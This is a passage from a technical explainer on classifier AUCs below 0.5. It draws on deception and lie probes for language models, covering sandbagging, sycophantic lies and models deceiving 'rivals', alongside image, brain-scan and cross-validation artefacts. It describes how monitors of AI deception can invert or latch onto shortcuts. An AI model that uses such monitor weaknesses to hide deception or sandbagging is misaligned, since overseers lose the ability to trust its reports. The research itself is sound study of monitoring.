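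That dataset contains 1,486 questions, each answered once by a normal assistant and once by a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes separated the two kinds of answer well, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.94. But they could have done so by detecting the instruction to play a character, because only the false answers came with one. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, the AUC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and that of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The new probe's AUC stayed at 0.976.

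Compliance does not explain every reversal in the study. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had near-perfect AUCs on all three tests but an AUC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction. The researchers conclude that other shortcuts probably remain to be found.

The reversal in Jayabahu's experiment with allies and rivals, described earlier, has a similar cause. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the model has been trained to give are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could learn to follow either. The probes reversed almost completely with rivals, where the two are always opposite, which shows that they followed the trained answer. Jayabahu therefore recommends training on both honest and deceptive conversations where labelled examples exist, and warns that an AUC below 0.5 does not by itself show that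 the model no longer represents the truth.

### When true statements count as lies

A ranking can also reverse because the label means something different in the two datasets. Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on five kinds of statement:

- Definitional statements are true by definition, such as "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical statements describe the world, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level".
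- Logical statements concern what follows from what.
- Fictional statements are true within a story, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
- Ethical statements say whether an action is wrong.

Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. From definitional to empirical statements, for example, the AUC was 0.99.

The researchers also made an "expectation-inverted" dataset. It uses ordinary true and false statements, but a prompt first asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so the researchers count true ones as lies because they violate that expectation. The labels for a pair of statements are as follows:

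| Statement | Ordinary dataset | Expectation-inverted dataset |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is the capital of France." | Honest | Lie |
| "Berlin is the capital of France." | Lie | Honest |

The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of ordinary statement. The training labels are enough to explain why this is below 0.5, because literally true statements in that set were labelled as lies. If the researchers had labelled the statements by literal truth instead, every label would have been reversed. Logistic regression would then have produced the same weights with opposite signs, and the AUC would have been about 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The probe therefore separates true statements from false ones fairly well, but scores them in the reverse order.

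The labels do not explain why the figure is 0.72 rather than close to 1. Results in the other direction suggest that the prompt also changes how the model represents the statements. Probes trained on ordinary statements had AUCs of only about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, where a probe that followed literal truth perfectly would have scored 0 and one that followed the user's expectations perfectly would have scored 1. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, despite the conflicting labels.

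Sycophantic lies are a useful comparison because their labels have a more ordinary meaning. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a supposed expert had stated an opinion. If the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert, they labelled the new answer a lie. Probes trained on four kinds of ordinary statement, excluding ethical ones, had an AUC of 0.62 on these lies. In the base version of the model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, the AUC was 0.74. Transfer was poor in both cases, but the ranking did not reverse.

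### Scores that measure simplicity or length

Inversions appeared in image models well before the recent work on language-model probes. The best-known case comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Some generative models can calculate the probability density *p*(x) of any image x. Researchers expected unfamiliar images to have low densities, so they used low density to detect them.

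In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs gave higher densities to SVHN, a collection of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Using low density to detect house numbers therefore gives an AUC of 0.083. Models trained on SVHN, however, gave lower densities to CIFAR-10's photographs, as expected.

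Serrà and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, traced the reversal to the simplicity of the images. A density can be converted into a code length, which is the number of bits that the model would need to store the image. House numbers often have large smooth areas, where each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so they need few bits even if the model has never seen one. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the image's size under a general-purpose compression program:

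S(x) = −log₂ *p*(x) − L(x)

The corrected score S is the image's code length under the model minus L(x), its compressed size under a general compression program, both in bits. A higher S means the image is less familiar. Suppose a photograph needs 10,000 bits under the model and 13,000 under the general program, while a house number needs 6,000 and 6,500. The house number looks more familiar by the model's code length alone, because it needs fewer bits. But its corrected score is −500, compared with −3,000 for the photograph, so after the correction it looks less familiar.

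With this correction, the AUC was 0.950 for the model Glow and 0.929 for the model PixelCNN++. The size of the improvement is strong evidence that simplicity was the main cause of the reversal, but it does not explain why the models learned to score images this way.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) argues that models such as Glow mostly learn how neighbouring pixels are related, which is similar in many kinds of image, and learn little about what the images show. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give images of house numbers high densities yet almost never generate one. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and simple images can occupy a region with very little volume. Both explanations are compatible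 with the idea that simple images get high densities.

Prompt length may play a similar role in language models. *Rift* (2026) describes deception detectors trained on one family of models and tested on another. In the original data, the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so the detectors could have used length as a clue. When the researchers added filler text to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal, transfer between the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families remained good, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfers involving a third family, Phi-3, collapsed or inverted.

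This suggests that length had helped the detectors on Phi-3, but the filler may also have changed the activations in other ways. The paper calls the Phi-3 result unresolved. Comparing several kinds of filler of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

### Brain scans with added noise

*Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (Roberts, John and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that predict a person's sex from a brain scan. One was pretrained on UK Biobank, a very large British collection, before the researchers fine-tuned it on a smaller public dataset of 566 scans. The other was their new model, which describes each scan with a small number of whole-image patterns. They trained both on clean scans and added noise only to the test scans.

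Noise is given as an image signal-to-noise ratio, which is different from the ratio for classifier scores used earlier. On clean scans, the pre-trained network had a mean AUC of 0.991 and the new model 0.931. The pre-trained network was still ahead at an image ratio of 4, but no longer at 1. The table shows the pre-trained network's results at the three highest noise levels, averaged over five splits of the data. The 95% intervals are calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

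| Image signal-to-noise ratio | Pre-trained network, mean AUC | Standard deviation over splits | 95% interval for the mean | New model, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.242 | 0.18 to 0.78 | 0.883 |
| 1/4 | 0.308 | 0.124 | 0.15 to 0.46 | 0.795 |
| 1/9 | 0.454 | 0.129 | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.747 |

Only the middle row suggests an inversion, and the evidence is weak. Adjusting for the choice among three noise levels widens its interval to about 0.09 to 0.53, which includes 0.5. The five splits also share much of their training data, so they are not fully independent. The AUC rises again when the noise increases further, which would be odd if noise steadily strengthened a reversed signal. Roberts and colleagues cautiously describe the results as "at or below chance".

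However, the pre-trained network's scores were probably not random. Each split had about 113 test scans, and random scores on that many would give AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.055. The standard deviation at a ratio of 1 was more than four times as large. Although the mean AUC was 0.479, some of the fine-tuned networks must have had AUCs well above or well below chance on the noisy scans. The new model's results show that these scans still contained useful information. The researchers do not explain why the pre-trained network's ranking varied so much between splits.

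The same paper also contains a simulated reversal with a known cause. The task is to tell whether two objects in an image are close together or far apart. In training, close pairs appear on one side of the image and distant pairs on the other, and the test swaps the sides. An ordinary vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches, had a mean AUC of 0.388 over 80 training runs and fell below 0.5 in 55 of them. A version that ignored position had an AUC of 1.000 in all 80.

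The ordinary network's mean is far from 0 because distance and position predicted the label equally well in training, so individual runs could rely on either or both. Only the random samples and starting weights changed between runs. A single run could therefore have been misleading about whether this shift reverses the ranking.

The paper reports another AUC below 0.5 that is easier to dismiss. The researchers used scans from 66 patients to predict who would benefit from electrical stimulation of the brain. One network had an AUC of 0.287 when they tested it by leaving out one patient at a time, but 0.794 on patients from another hospital. Only five of the 66 patients had failed to benefit. With so few, random scores would give AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.135, so 0.287 is not good evidence of a reversal.

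### Sorting the causes

These cases differ both in what caused the reversal and in how certain it is that a reversal occurred.

| Case | AUC | Cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie probes on the compliance test | 0.032 to 0.393, with one exception | Reversed shortcut | Strong. The test reverses the link, and a probe trained without the shortcut succeeds. |
| Truth probes on conversations with rivals | 0.006 | Reversed shortcut | Strong. Truth and the trained answer agree with allies and conflict with rivals. |
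| Simulated objects with swapped sides | 0.388 on average | Reversed shortcut | Strong. A network that ignores position makes no ranking errors. |
| Expectation-inverted statements | About 0.28 | Changed label meaning | Strong for the direction of the ranking, but the labels do not explain its weakness. |
| House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.083 | Nuisance quantity: image simplicity | Good. Correcting for simplicity restores the ranking. |
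| Deception detectors on Phi-3 | Some below 0.5 | Possibly a nuisance quantity: prompt length | Unresolved. The filler text may have had other effects. |
| Roleplaying probes on sandbagging | 0.157 to 0.273 | Possibly a reversed shortcut | The reversal is clear, but its cause is untested. |
| Brain scans at a ratio of 1/4 | 0.308 | Unknown | Unresolved. The reversal itself is uncertain. |

Whether a reversal counts as a reversed shortcut or a changed label depends partly on what the researchers want to measure. The compliance test and the expectation-inverted dataset both contain true statements that go against a request, but one study labels them honest and the other labels them lies. A probe that detected only whether an answer complied with the request would look inverted in the study that labels them honest and perfect in the other, even though it scored answers by the same rule in both.

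## How can a real reversal be told from noise or an artefact?

A small test set can produce an AUC below 0.5 by chance. Some ways of splitting or combining data also push the AUC below 0.5, even if the classifier has learned nothing or ranks examples well within every group.

### Sampling error

If the scores have no relation to the label, the AUC varies around 0.5 from one test set to the next, with a standard error of

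SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. Morita, in *Variance of the ROC AUC*, derives this formula by working out how much the positive–negative pairs overlap. With random scores, each pair is like a coin flip, which has a variance of 1/4. With 20 positives and 20 negatives there are 400 pairs, and if they were independent the standard error would be only 0.025. But each example belongs to 20 pairs, so one positive with an unusually high score puts many of them in the right order at once. Two pairs that share a positive are both in the right order with a probability of 1/3, because the shared example must have the highest of three random scores. For independent pairs the probability would be 1/4. Adding up the extra 1/12 for all overlapping pairs gives the formula, and the standard error becomes 0.092.

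On such a test set, a classifier that guesses at random will therefore have an AUC between 0.32 and 0.68 about 95% of the time, so an AUC of 0.35 is consistent with chance. With 420 positives and 512 negatives, the standard error is 0.019. An AUC of 0.16 is then about 18 standard errors below 0.5, which is far too low to be chance.

The size of the rarer class limits how precisely ROC-AUC can be estimated. With five positives, the standard error stays above 0.129 however many negatives there are. Morita calculates that if 10% of the examples are positive, a standard error of 0.01 requires about 9,300 examples.

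This formula only helps to judge whether an AUC is compatible with random scores. A bootstrap gives an interval around the measured value. It draws thousands of new test sets of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once in a set and others not at all. It then calculates the AUC on each set and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On a simulated test set of 2,000 examples with an AUC of 0.869, Morita got a standard error of 0.0089 from the bootstrap and 0.0085 from a general version of the formula.

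A bootstrap interval that lies entirely below 0.5 is evidence of an inversion. However, it only measures uncertainty from the choice of test examples, because the classifier stays the same. It also fails at extreme AUCs. If every negative in the test set outscores every positive, every resampled AUC is 0 and the interval has no width, even if there are only six examples.

A permutation test handles that case better. It shuffles the labels among the test examples many times and counts how often the resulting AUC is at least as far from 0.5 as the measured one. With three positives and three negatives, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, one of which gives an AUC of 0 and another an AUC of 1. A perfect reversal then has a two-sided *p*-value of 2/20, or 0.10, and could easily be chance. The test should count both directions unless the researchers predicted an inversion before they saw the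 result.

### Related examples and repeated tests

Both methods assume that the examples are independent. Suppose a test set contains 20 true and 20 false facts, each in ten wordings, and the classifier gives all wordings of a fact nearly the same score. The formula for 200 positives and 200 negatives gives a standard error of 0.029, but the actual standard error is close to 0.092. An AUC of 0.35 would appear to be more than five standard errors below chance but would actually be less than two below.

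To correct for this, researchers can resample whole facts instead of single sentences in the bootstrap. In the permutation test, they can shuffle labels between facts, keeping the same label for all sentences about a fact. If each fact instead appears as a statement and its negation, with opposite labels, the permutation test can swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

Related examples should also stay together when the data are split. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which studies probes for students' misconceptions, uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. It puts all questions about the same mathematical skill in the same fifth, so the probes are always tested on skills they weren't trained on. A drawback is that some test sets lack some rare classes.

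Testing many combinations of datasets produces some significant results by chance. A transfer matrix is a table of scores for every pair of training set and test set. With six datasets, 30 of its cells pair different datasets. If all the probes were useless, about 1.5 of these cells would be significant at the 5% level on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For test sets with 20 positives and 20 negatives, this lowers the AUC limit for a significant inversion from 0.32 to 0.21.

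The correction may be too strict, because cells that share a test set or a probe tend to be high or low together. A permutation test can allow for this. It shuffles the labels of each test set, using the same shuffle for every probe tested on that set, and records the most extreme result in the whole table, measured in standard errors. After many repetitions, a cell computed with the original labels is significant at the 5% level if it is more extreme than 95% of the recorded results.

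### When the split pushes scores below chance

Leave-one-out testing trains a classifier on all examples except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every example. Suppose there are 50 positives and 50 negatives, and the classifier ignores its input and always predicts the more common class in the training data. When a positive is left out, the training data contain 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative". When a negative is left out, it predicts "positive". The accuracy is therefore 0%, although the same rule would be right half the time on new data with equal classes. If the classifier's score is the share of positives in its training data, every positive scores 49/99 and every negative 50/99, so the AUC is also 0.

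Ordinary classifiers can behave in a similar way. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, explain this by splitting the score into two parts:

log odds of class 1 = log(*f*₁(x) / *f*₂(x)) + log(π₁ / π₂)

The first part compares how likely the input x is in each class. The second part depends only on the proportions π₁ and π₂ of the two classes in the training data. If the inputs carry little information, the second part largely determines the order of the scores, and it always favours the class that is under-represented in the test data. In simulations with ten-fold cross-validation, the AUC on random data could fall below 0.3.

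Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on several methods using random inputs and labels, so there was nothing to learn. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting linear probes, had a mean AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. Logistic regression scored lower because its predictions stayed closer to the average of the training labels.

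The bias is strongest when the classifier is weak. On 49 public datasets, Austin and colleagues raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81 by correcting for it. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 before the correction, and none was below 0.4 afterwards. The gains were much smaller in published medical studies with fairly good classifiers. For example, the AUC for predicting side effects of a cancer treatment rose from 0.817 to 0.833. This bias may have contributed to the AUC of 0.287 in the brain-stimulation study described earlier, which used leave-one-out testing.

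There are several ways to avoid the problem:

- Parker and colleagues recommend calculating the AUC separately in each test fold and averaging the results. Class proportions do not affect the order of the scores within a fold. This is impossible in leave-one-out testing because a single example does not make a pair.
- Austin and colleagues remove one random training example of the opposite class each time they leave an example out. The class proportions in training are then always the same, and logistic regression has an average AUC of about 0.5 on random data.
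- Stratified splits, which give every fold the same class proportions, work only if the numbers divide exactly. When Austin and colleagues left out five examples at a time, the mean AUC on random data was 0.50 if 20% of the examples were positive, but below 0.45 if 10% were.

Cross-validation can also inflate the AUC. *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) describes an early analysis with an AUC of 0.995, which the researchers discarded because they had corrected for differences between laboratories before splitting the data. In their later permutation tests, they repeated every step fitted to the data, including this correction, after each shuffle of the labels. The same test can detect a biased split, because the AUC should average 0.5 when the labels are shuffled. A clearly different average means that the procedure is at fault.

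### Balanced pools

A split can produce a reversal even if the classes are equally common in every training and test set. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example from brain imaging. A participant sees two conditions, A and B, in four runs. The conditions have no effect, but the measured signal is always 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so that trial order favours neither condition.

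| Run | Signal in condition A | Signal in condition B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

Over all four runs, both conditions average 15, and a standard *t*-test correctly finds no difference. But when run 1 is held out for testing, A averages 16.7 in the remaining runs and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that a higher signal means A and gets both trials of run 1 wrong. It also gets both trials wrong when any other run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%. Averaging the AUC over runs does not fix this, because the AUC is 0 in every run.

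This happens because trial order is unrelated to condition in the full data, so if it favours A in the training part, it must favour B in the rest. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the whole analysis on trial order alone, and also on simulated data with no effect. An accuracy of 0% on trial order would reveal the problem before anyone interpreted the brain data.

Something similar happened with linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. The experimenter shuffled the model's weights so that it could no longer represent whether a statement was true, then trained probes for truth. Their accuracy should have been about 50% but was well below that. The dataset had 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones. The probes were trained on 80% of these (2,400 statements) and tested on the other 20%, and each statement was represented by 5,120 activation values.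 With more values per statement than training examples, a probe can easily learn accidental patterns.

The experimenter attributed the very low accuracies to drawing the training and test sets from one small, balanced pool. Suppose the pool contains ten statements that mention India, five true and five false. If five true and three false statements land in the training set, the probe may learn that "India" suggests a true statement, but the two left for testing are both false. If the two sets were fully independent samples, an accidental pattern in one would be no more likely to reverse in the other than to recur. The very low accuracies did not return in a later test with 10,000 inputs made from random text.

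Sampling the training and test sets with replacement would remove the dependence between them, but the same statement could then appear in both. Keeping all the statements about one country in the same set is safer, because the probe is then never tested on a country it saw in training. Leaving out whole datasets can create the same dependence if a feature is balanced across the whole collection.

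### Anti-learning

Researchers call it anti-learning when classifiers consistently do worse than guessing on held-out data, even though the labels follow a definite rule. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| First input | Second input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | False |
| 0 | 1 | True |
| 1 | 0 | True |
| 1 | 1 | False |

If (1, 1) is left out, the most similar training examples are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are both true. A classifier that relies on similarity therefore wrongly predicts "true", and it also gets each of the other three points wrong when they are left out.

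Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, tested larger versions of this problem. One dataset contains all 256 combinations of eight binary inputs. Its label comes from combining the inputs in pairs by exclusive-or, then combining the results in the same way until one value is left. A second dataset does the same with randomly chosen inputs, some used more than once and some not at all. The third is a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. The last column is the label. Two rows with the same label agree in that column, so they agree in slightly fewer than half of the others. Each example is therefore slightly more similar to examples of the opposite class than to those of its own.

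Naive Bayes, a simple method that considers each input separately, had an accuracy of 0% on all three datasets in leave-one-out testing. For the eight-input dataset, this follows from the class counts. The full set has 128 true and 128 false combinations, and each input is 1 in half of each class. When a true combination is left out, each of its values occurs in 63 of the 127 remaining true combinations (49.6%) and in 64 of the 128 false ones (50%). All eight inputs and the class proportions then slightly favour "false", which is the wrong answer.

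The results also depended on the number of folds. A neural network was over 90% accurate with few folds but well below 50% with many. A lack of training data cannot explain this, because using more folds leaves more examples for training. Roadknight and colleagues still recommend leave-one-out testing as the safest, but Parker and colleagues advise against using it to estimate AUC on small datasets. The neural network's results support Parker and colleagues, because the network could evidently learn the rule from fewer examples than leave-one-out testing gave it.

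Anti-learning is less well established in real data. In *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013), Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues tried to tell stage 2 from stage 3 bowel cancer, using data on 462 patients at all stages. Across five methods and three sets of measurements, the mean accuracy was 46.7% with ten-fold cross-validation, 45.7% with five-fold cross-validation and 42.8% with a random third of the patients held out, compared with 80% to 98% on the training data.

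To explain this, the researchers made an artificial dataset of 4,096 combinations of 12 inputs. A neural network was about 90% accurate when most of the combinations were available, below 50% with fewer, and close to 50% with very few. They suggest that the cancer data are a small sample from a similarly complicated pattern. This is possible, but the accuracies on the cancer data were only a few points below 50%, and all came from the same patients. They report about 50% accuracy on random numbers, which is some evidence against a biased split. Shuffling the patients' own labels would be a closer comparison.

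Anti-learning involves no distribution shift, so it should already appear on held-out examples from the training distribution. It is an unlikely explanation for a probe that has an AUC of 0.97 on such examples and 0.16 on a far shift.

Testing on newly collected data is a further check, and can also reveal that a score is too high. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether a small language model's answers would cover at least half the points on a checklist. Its AUC was 0.683 in cross-validation on 100 prompts, about three standard errors above chance, but 0.509 on 193 new prompts. The new prompts were meant to come from the same distribution, but the share of positives fell from 58% to 28.5%, so an unintended shift may have contributed to the drop.

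### Pooling groups with different score levels

Suppose a test set combines two groups. Group A has 90 positives and 10 negatives, and group B has 10 positives and 90 negatives. The AUC is 0.9 within each group, but every score in B is higher than every score in A, perhaps because the texts in B are longer. The 10,000 positive–negative pairs fall into four kinds.

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
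|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | 810 |
| B | B | 900 | 810 |
| A | B | 8,100 | 0 |
| B | A | 100 | 100 |

Only 1,720 pairs are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.172. This is about eight standard errors below 0.5 and would be highly significant in a permutation test that shuffled labels across both groups. If the scores in A were all higher than those in B, the pooled AUC would be 0.972. If each group had 50 positives and 50 negatives, it would be 0.70 whichever group had the higher scores. A difference in score level therefore distorts the pooled AUC most when the groups also have very different class proportions.

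The pooled AUC is correct for a monitoring system that applies one threshold to a mixture of both groups. But it doesn't mean the classifier has reversed the concept, because the classifier ranks positives above negatives within each group. To test for a reversal, researchers should calculate the AUC within each group and shuffle labels only within groups.

Probes for malicious prompts show a milder form of this effect. David and colleagues compared the mean AUC across the seven held-out datasets that contained both classes with a pooled AUC, which ranks the prompts from all seven together.

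| Probe | Mean AUC | Pooled AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one position | 0.814 | 0.796 | 0.018 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 positions | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.018 |
| Small neural network, all positions | 0.844 | 0.747 | 0.097 |
| Attention, all positions | 0.918 | 0.810 | 0.108 |
| Selected maximum values, all positions | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.040 |

The last three probes are non-linear. The attention probe ranks first by mean AUC but third by pooled AUC. The researchers conclude that non-linear probes keep the order of examples within a dataset, but their scores are not comparable between datasets.

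The comparison cannot isolate the effect of non-linearity. Each held-out dataset had its own newly trained probe, so some of the differences in score level may come from training. The mean also counts all seven datasets equally, while the pooled AUC depends more on the large ones, which have up to 15,000 prompts compared with 546 in the smallest. The share of malicious prompts varied from 30% to 99% across datasets, which makes any difference in score level distort the pooled AUC more.

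### A checklist for an AUC below 0.5

A small *p*-value cannot rule out swapped labels or a pooling artefact, so researchers should check for these before they calculate an interval. An AUC that stays below 0.5 through all five steps is very likely a real inversion.

1. **Label coding.** Read some of the highest- and lowest-scoring examples along with their labels. Confirm that "positive" means the same in training and testing, and that no software has chosen the score direction automatically.
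2. **Group composition.** List the sources, topics and formats in the test set, with the number of positives and negatives in each, and calculate the AUC within each group. If these AUCs are above 0.5 and only the pooled one is below it, the cause is a difference in score levels between groups.
3. **Split.** Find out whether the training and test examples came from the same pool. If they did, keep related examples together, avoid pooling scores from different folds, and repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels to see whether the AUC averages 0.5. A classifier trained on one dataset and tested on a separately collected one usually avoids this problem, but a target-trained reference may not.
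4. **Interval.** Calculate a bootstrap interval that treats related examples as one unit, and correct for the number of cells tested. The upper end should be below 0.5.
5. **Repetition.** Retrain the classifier with different random seeds and training samples, and report how many runs fall below 0.5. Then try other models and, if possible, newly collected test data. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all read the same texts.

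## Can an inverted classifier be repaired by reversing its scores?

Reversing the scores of a classifier with an AUC of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.8, so people often say that its AUC is "really" 0.8. A quiz in Google's online machine-learning course gives similar advice, explaining that if a model reliably puts examples in the wrong class, swapping its predictions makes it better than chance without retraining. But the evidence for deciding when to reverse the scores usually comes from the labels of the test set itself.

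Using the test labels to decide whether to reverse the scores fits one more parameter to the test set. Reversing is legitimate only if the decision is based on other evidence, such as a separate labelled sample of the new data or a theoretical prediction made in advance.

### Why the training data do not reveal the sign

The deception probes trained on roleplaying had AUCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so reversing their scores would give AUCs of 0.73 to 0.84. The experimenter does not consider this a general fix, because choosing the sign for a new dataset requires labelled examples from that dataset. The reversed probes would also fail on roleplaying, where their AUC would drop from about 0.9 to about 0.1. Using the probes in a monitor would therefore require identifying the kind of text before deciding whether to reverse the score.

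Even for one pair of datasets, technical choices can determine whether reversing a probe's scores helps or hurts. The AUC of 0.157 came from a probe that read a layer about a quarter of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports an AUC of 0.606 on sandbagging for an ordinary roleplaying probe that read a layer near the middle of the same model. In a follow-up to the first experiment, using Llama-3.2-3B, the AUC was 0.221 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response and 0.577 for a separately trained probe that averaged only the last four tokens.

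Martineau, Behera and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability*, make the same argument about forecasts. They trained classifiers to predict, up to a year ahead, whether malaria cases in a South African district would be above or below the usual number for the month. Some combinations of predictors and lead times had accuracies and AUCs below 0.5. Reversing those forecasts would have been fair if the training data had given a reason to, but accuracy on the training data was well above 0.5. The forecasters could have discovered the problem only after the outcomes were known.

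Martineau and colleagues interpret these values as an absence of skill. That is reasonable, because their data cover only 23 years and they used a separate model for each calendar month. They also split the classes at the median and left out two samples at a time, which can push a useless classifier's measured performance below chance. Reversing a useless forecast would not improve next year's forecast. An absence of skill does not explain the sandbagging results, which lie far outside the range of sampling error and come from a separate dataset.

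Jayabahu tested two probes on the same model under the same system prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations under that prompt had an AUC of 0.080, while the one trained under a different prompt had an AUC of 0.986. Accuracy with allies therefore didn't predict which probe would need its scores reversed. The model's rate of deception didn't predict this either. Under two other closely matched conditions, the model deceived rivals in 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, yet probes trained separately for each had AUCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

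### How many labels it takes

A researcher could label some of the new data just to decide whether to reverse the scores. A simple method is to form pairs of one positive and one negative example, using each example only once, and reverse the scores if the positive has the lower score in most pairs.

With a true AUC of 0.2, each pair has a 20% chance of voting for the wrong sign. The chance that at least five out of nine do so is

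Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.02

Nine pairs are therefore enough for 98% confidence. The number rises quickly as the AUC approaches 0.5.

| True AUC | AUC after reversing | Pairs needed for a 2% risk of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 23 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | about 100 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | about 420 |

Finding out whether to reverse the scores takes the most labelled examples when the AUC is close to 0.5, where reversing helps least. Comparing the average scores of the two classes uses the labels more efficiently. If the scores are normal with equal spreads, this lowers the risk of choosing the wrong direction with nine examples per class from 2% to 0.6%, and at an AUC of 0.45 it takes about 270 examples per class instead of 420. More labels are needed when positives are rare. If only 1% of cases are positive, finding nine of them means labelling about 900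 cases.

### Reversing or retraining

The same labels could be used to train a new classifier. In the earlier two-feature example, reversing the scores raises the AUC from 0.171 to 0.829, but retraining raises it to 0.943. The reversed score subtracts both features, so it uses the shortcut correctly but counts the concept as evidence against the positive class. If the shortcut later returned to its old direction, the reversed classifier would fail again.

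Jayabahu's experiment also shows a difference between retraining a probe and reversing it. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on conversations with rivals. In four of the models, the cosine between the old and new weights was between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas reversing a probe gives a cosine of −1. The new probes had about twice as many training examples as the old ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from including rivals.

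Retraining needs more labels than choosing a sign, and how many more depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a probe reads *d* independent activations with equal spread, and the best possible weights would have an SNR of 3, for an AUC of 0.98. A simple way to retrain is to use the difference between the two classes' average activations as the weights. With *n* labelled examples per class, the SNR is then roughly

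SNR ≈ 9 / √(9 + 2*d*/*n*)

The term 2*d*/*n* is the sampling noise in the weights, added up over all dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions, a probe retrained on nine examples per class has an AUC of only about 0.58. Using those labels to reverse an old probe with an AUC of 0.2 would be better, since that gives 0.8. Retraining needs about 170 examples per class to overtake the reversed probe, or about five with 100 dimensions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the number needed for a real probe could lie between five and 170.

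Another option is to keep the original training data but limit the probe to selected principal components. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection* tested this method and improved on starting AUCs of 0.706 on one version of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. Both starting values were above 0.5, so the gains do not show whether the method can repair an inversion.

### The bias from reporting the larger value

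Some researchers avoid the question by reporting whichever is larger, AUC or 1 − AUC. This makes a useless classifier look slightly useful, because every chance result below 0.5 becomes one above it. If the scores carry no signal and the AUC is roughly normal around 0.5 with standard error SE, the expected report is

0.5 + SE × √(2/π) ≈ 0.5 + 0.80 × SE

With 20 examples per class, the standard error is 0.092 and the expected reported AUC is 0.574. The expected reported AUC falls to 0.533 with 100 examples per class and 0.515 with 500.

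The bias is small for any single result, but averaging many results does not remove it. In a transfer matrix with 30 cells where the classifier is useless, and 20 examples per class in each, the mean reported AUC for those cells would be about 0.574. That would be seven standard errors above chance if the cells were independent. The rule also hides real failures. The 30 transfers in the deception-probe experiment had a mean AUC of 0.468, and reversing only the five roleplaying-to-sandbagging results would raise it to 0.565. Readers would then see weak positive transfer, even though five probes had ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

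A researcher who wants to report a reversed AUC can use one part of the labelled data to decide whether to reverse the scores, then calculate the AUC on the rest. They should report the original AUC beside it.

### Software that chooses the direction

A researcher can also reverse scores without knowing it. By default, the widely used R package pROC (`direction="auto"`) compares the median scores of the two classes and assumes the class with the higher median should score higher. A classifier with an AUC of 0.2 will therefore usually appear to have an AUC of 0.8.

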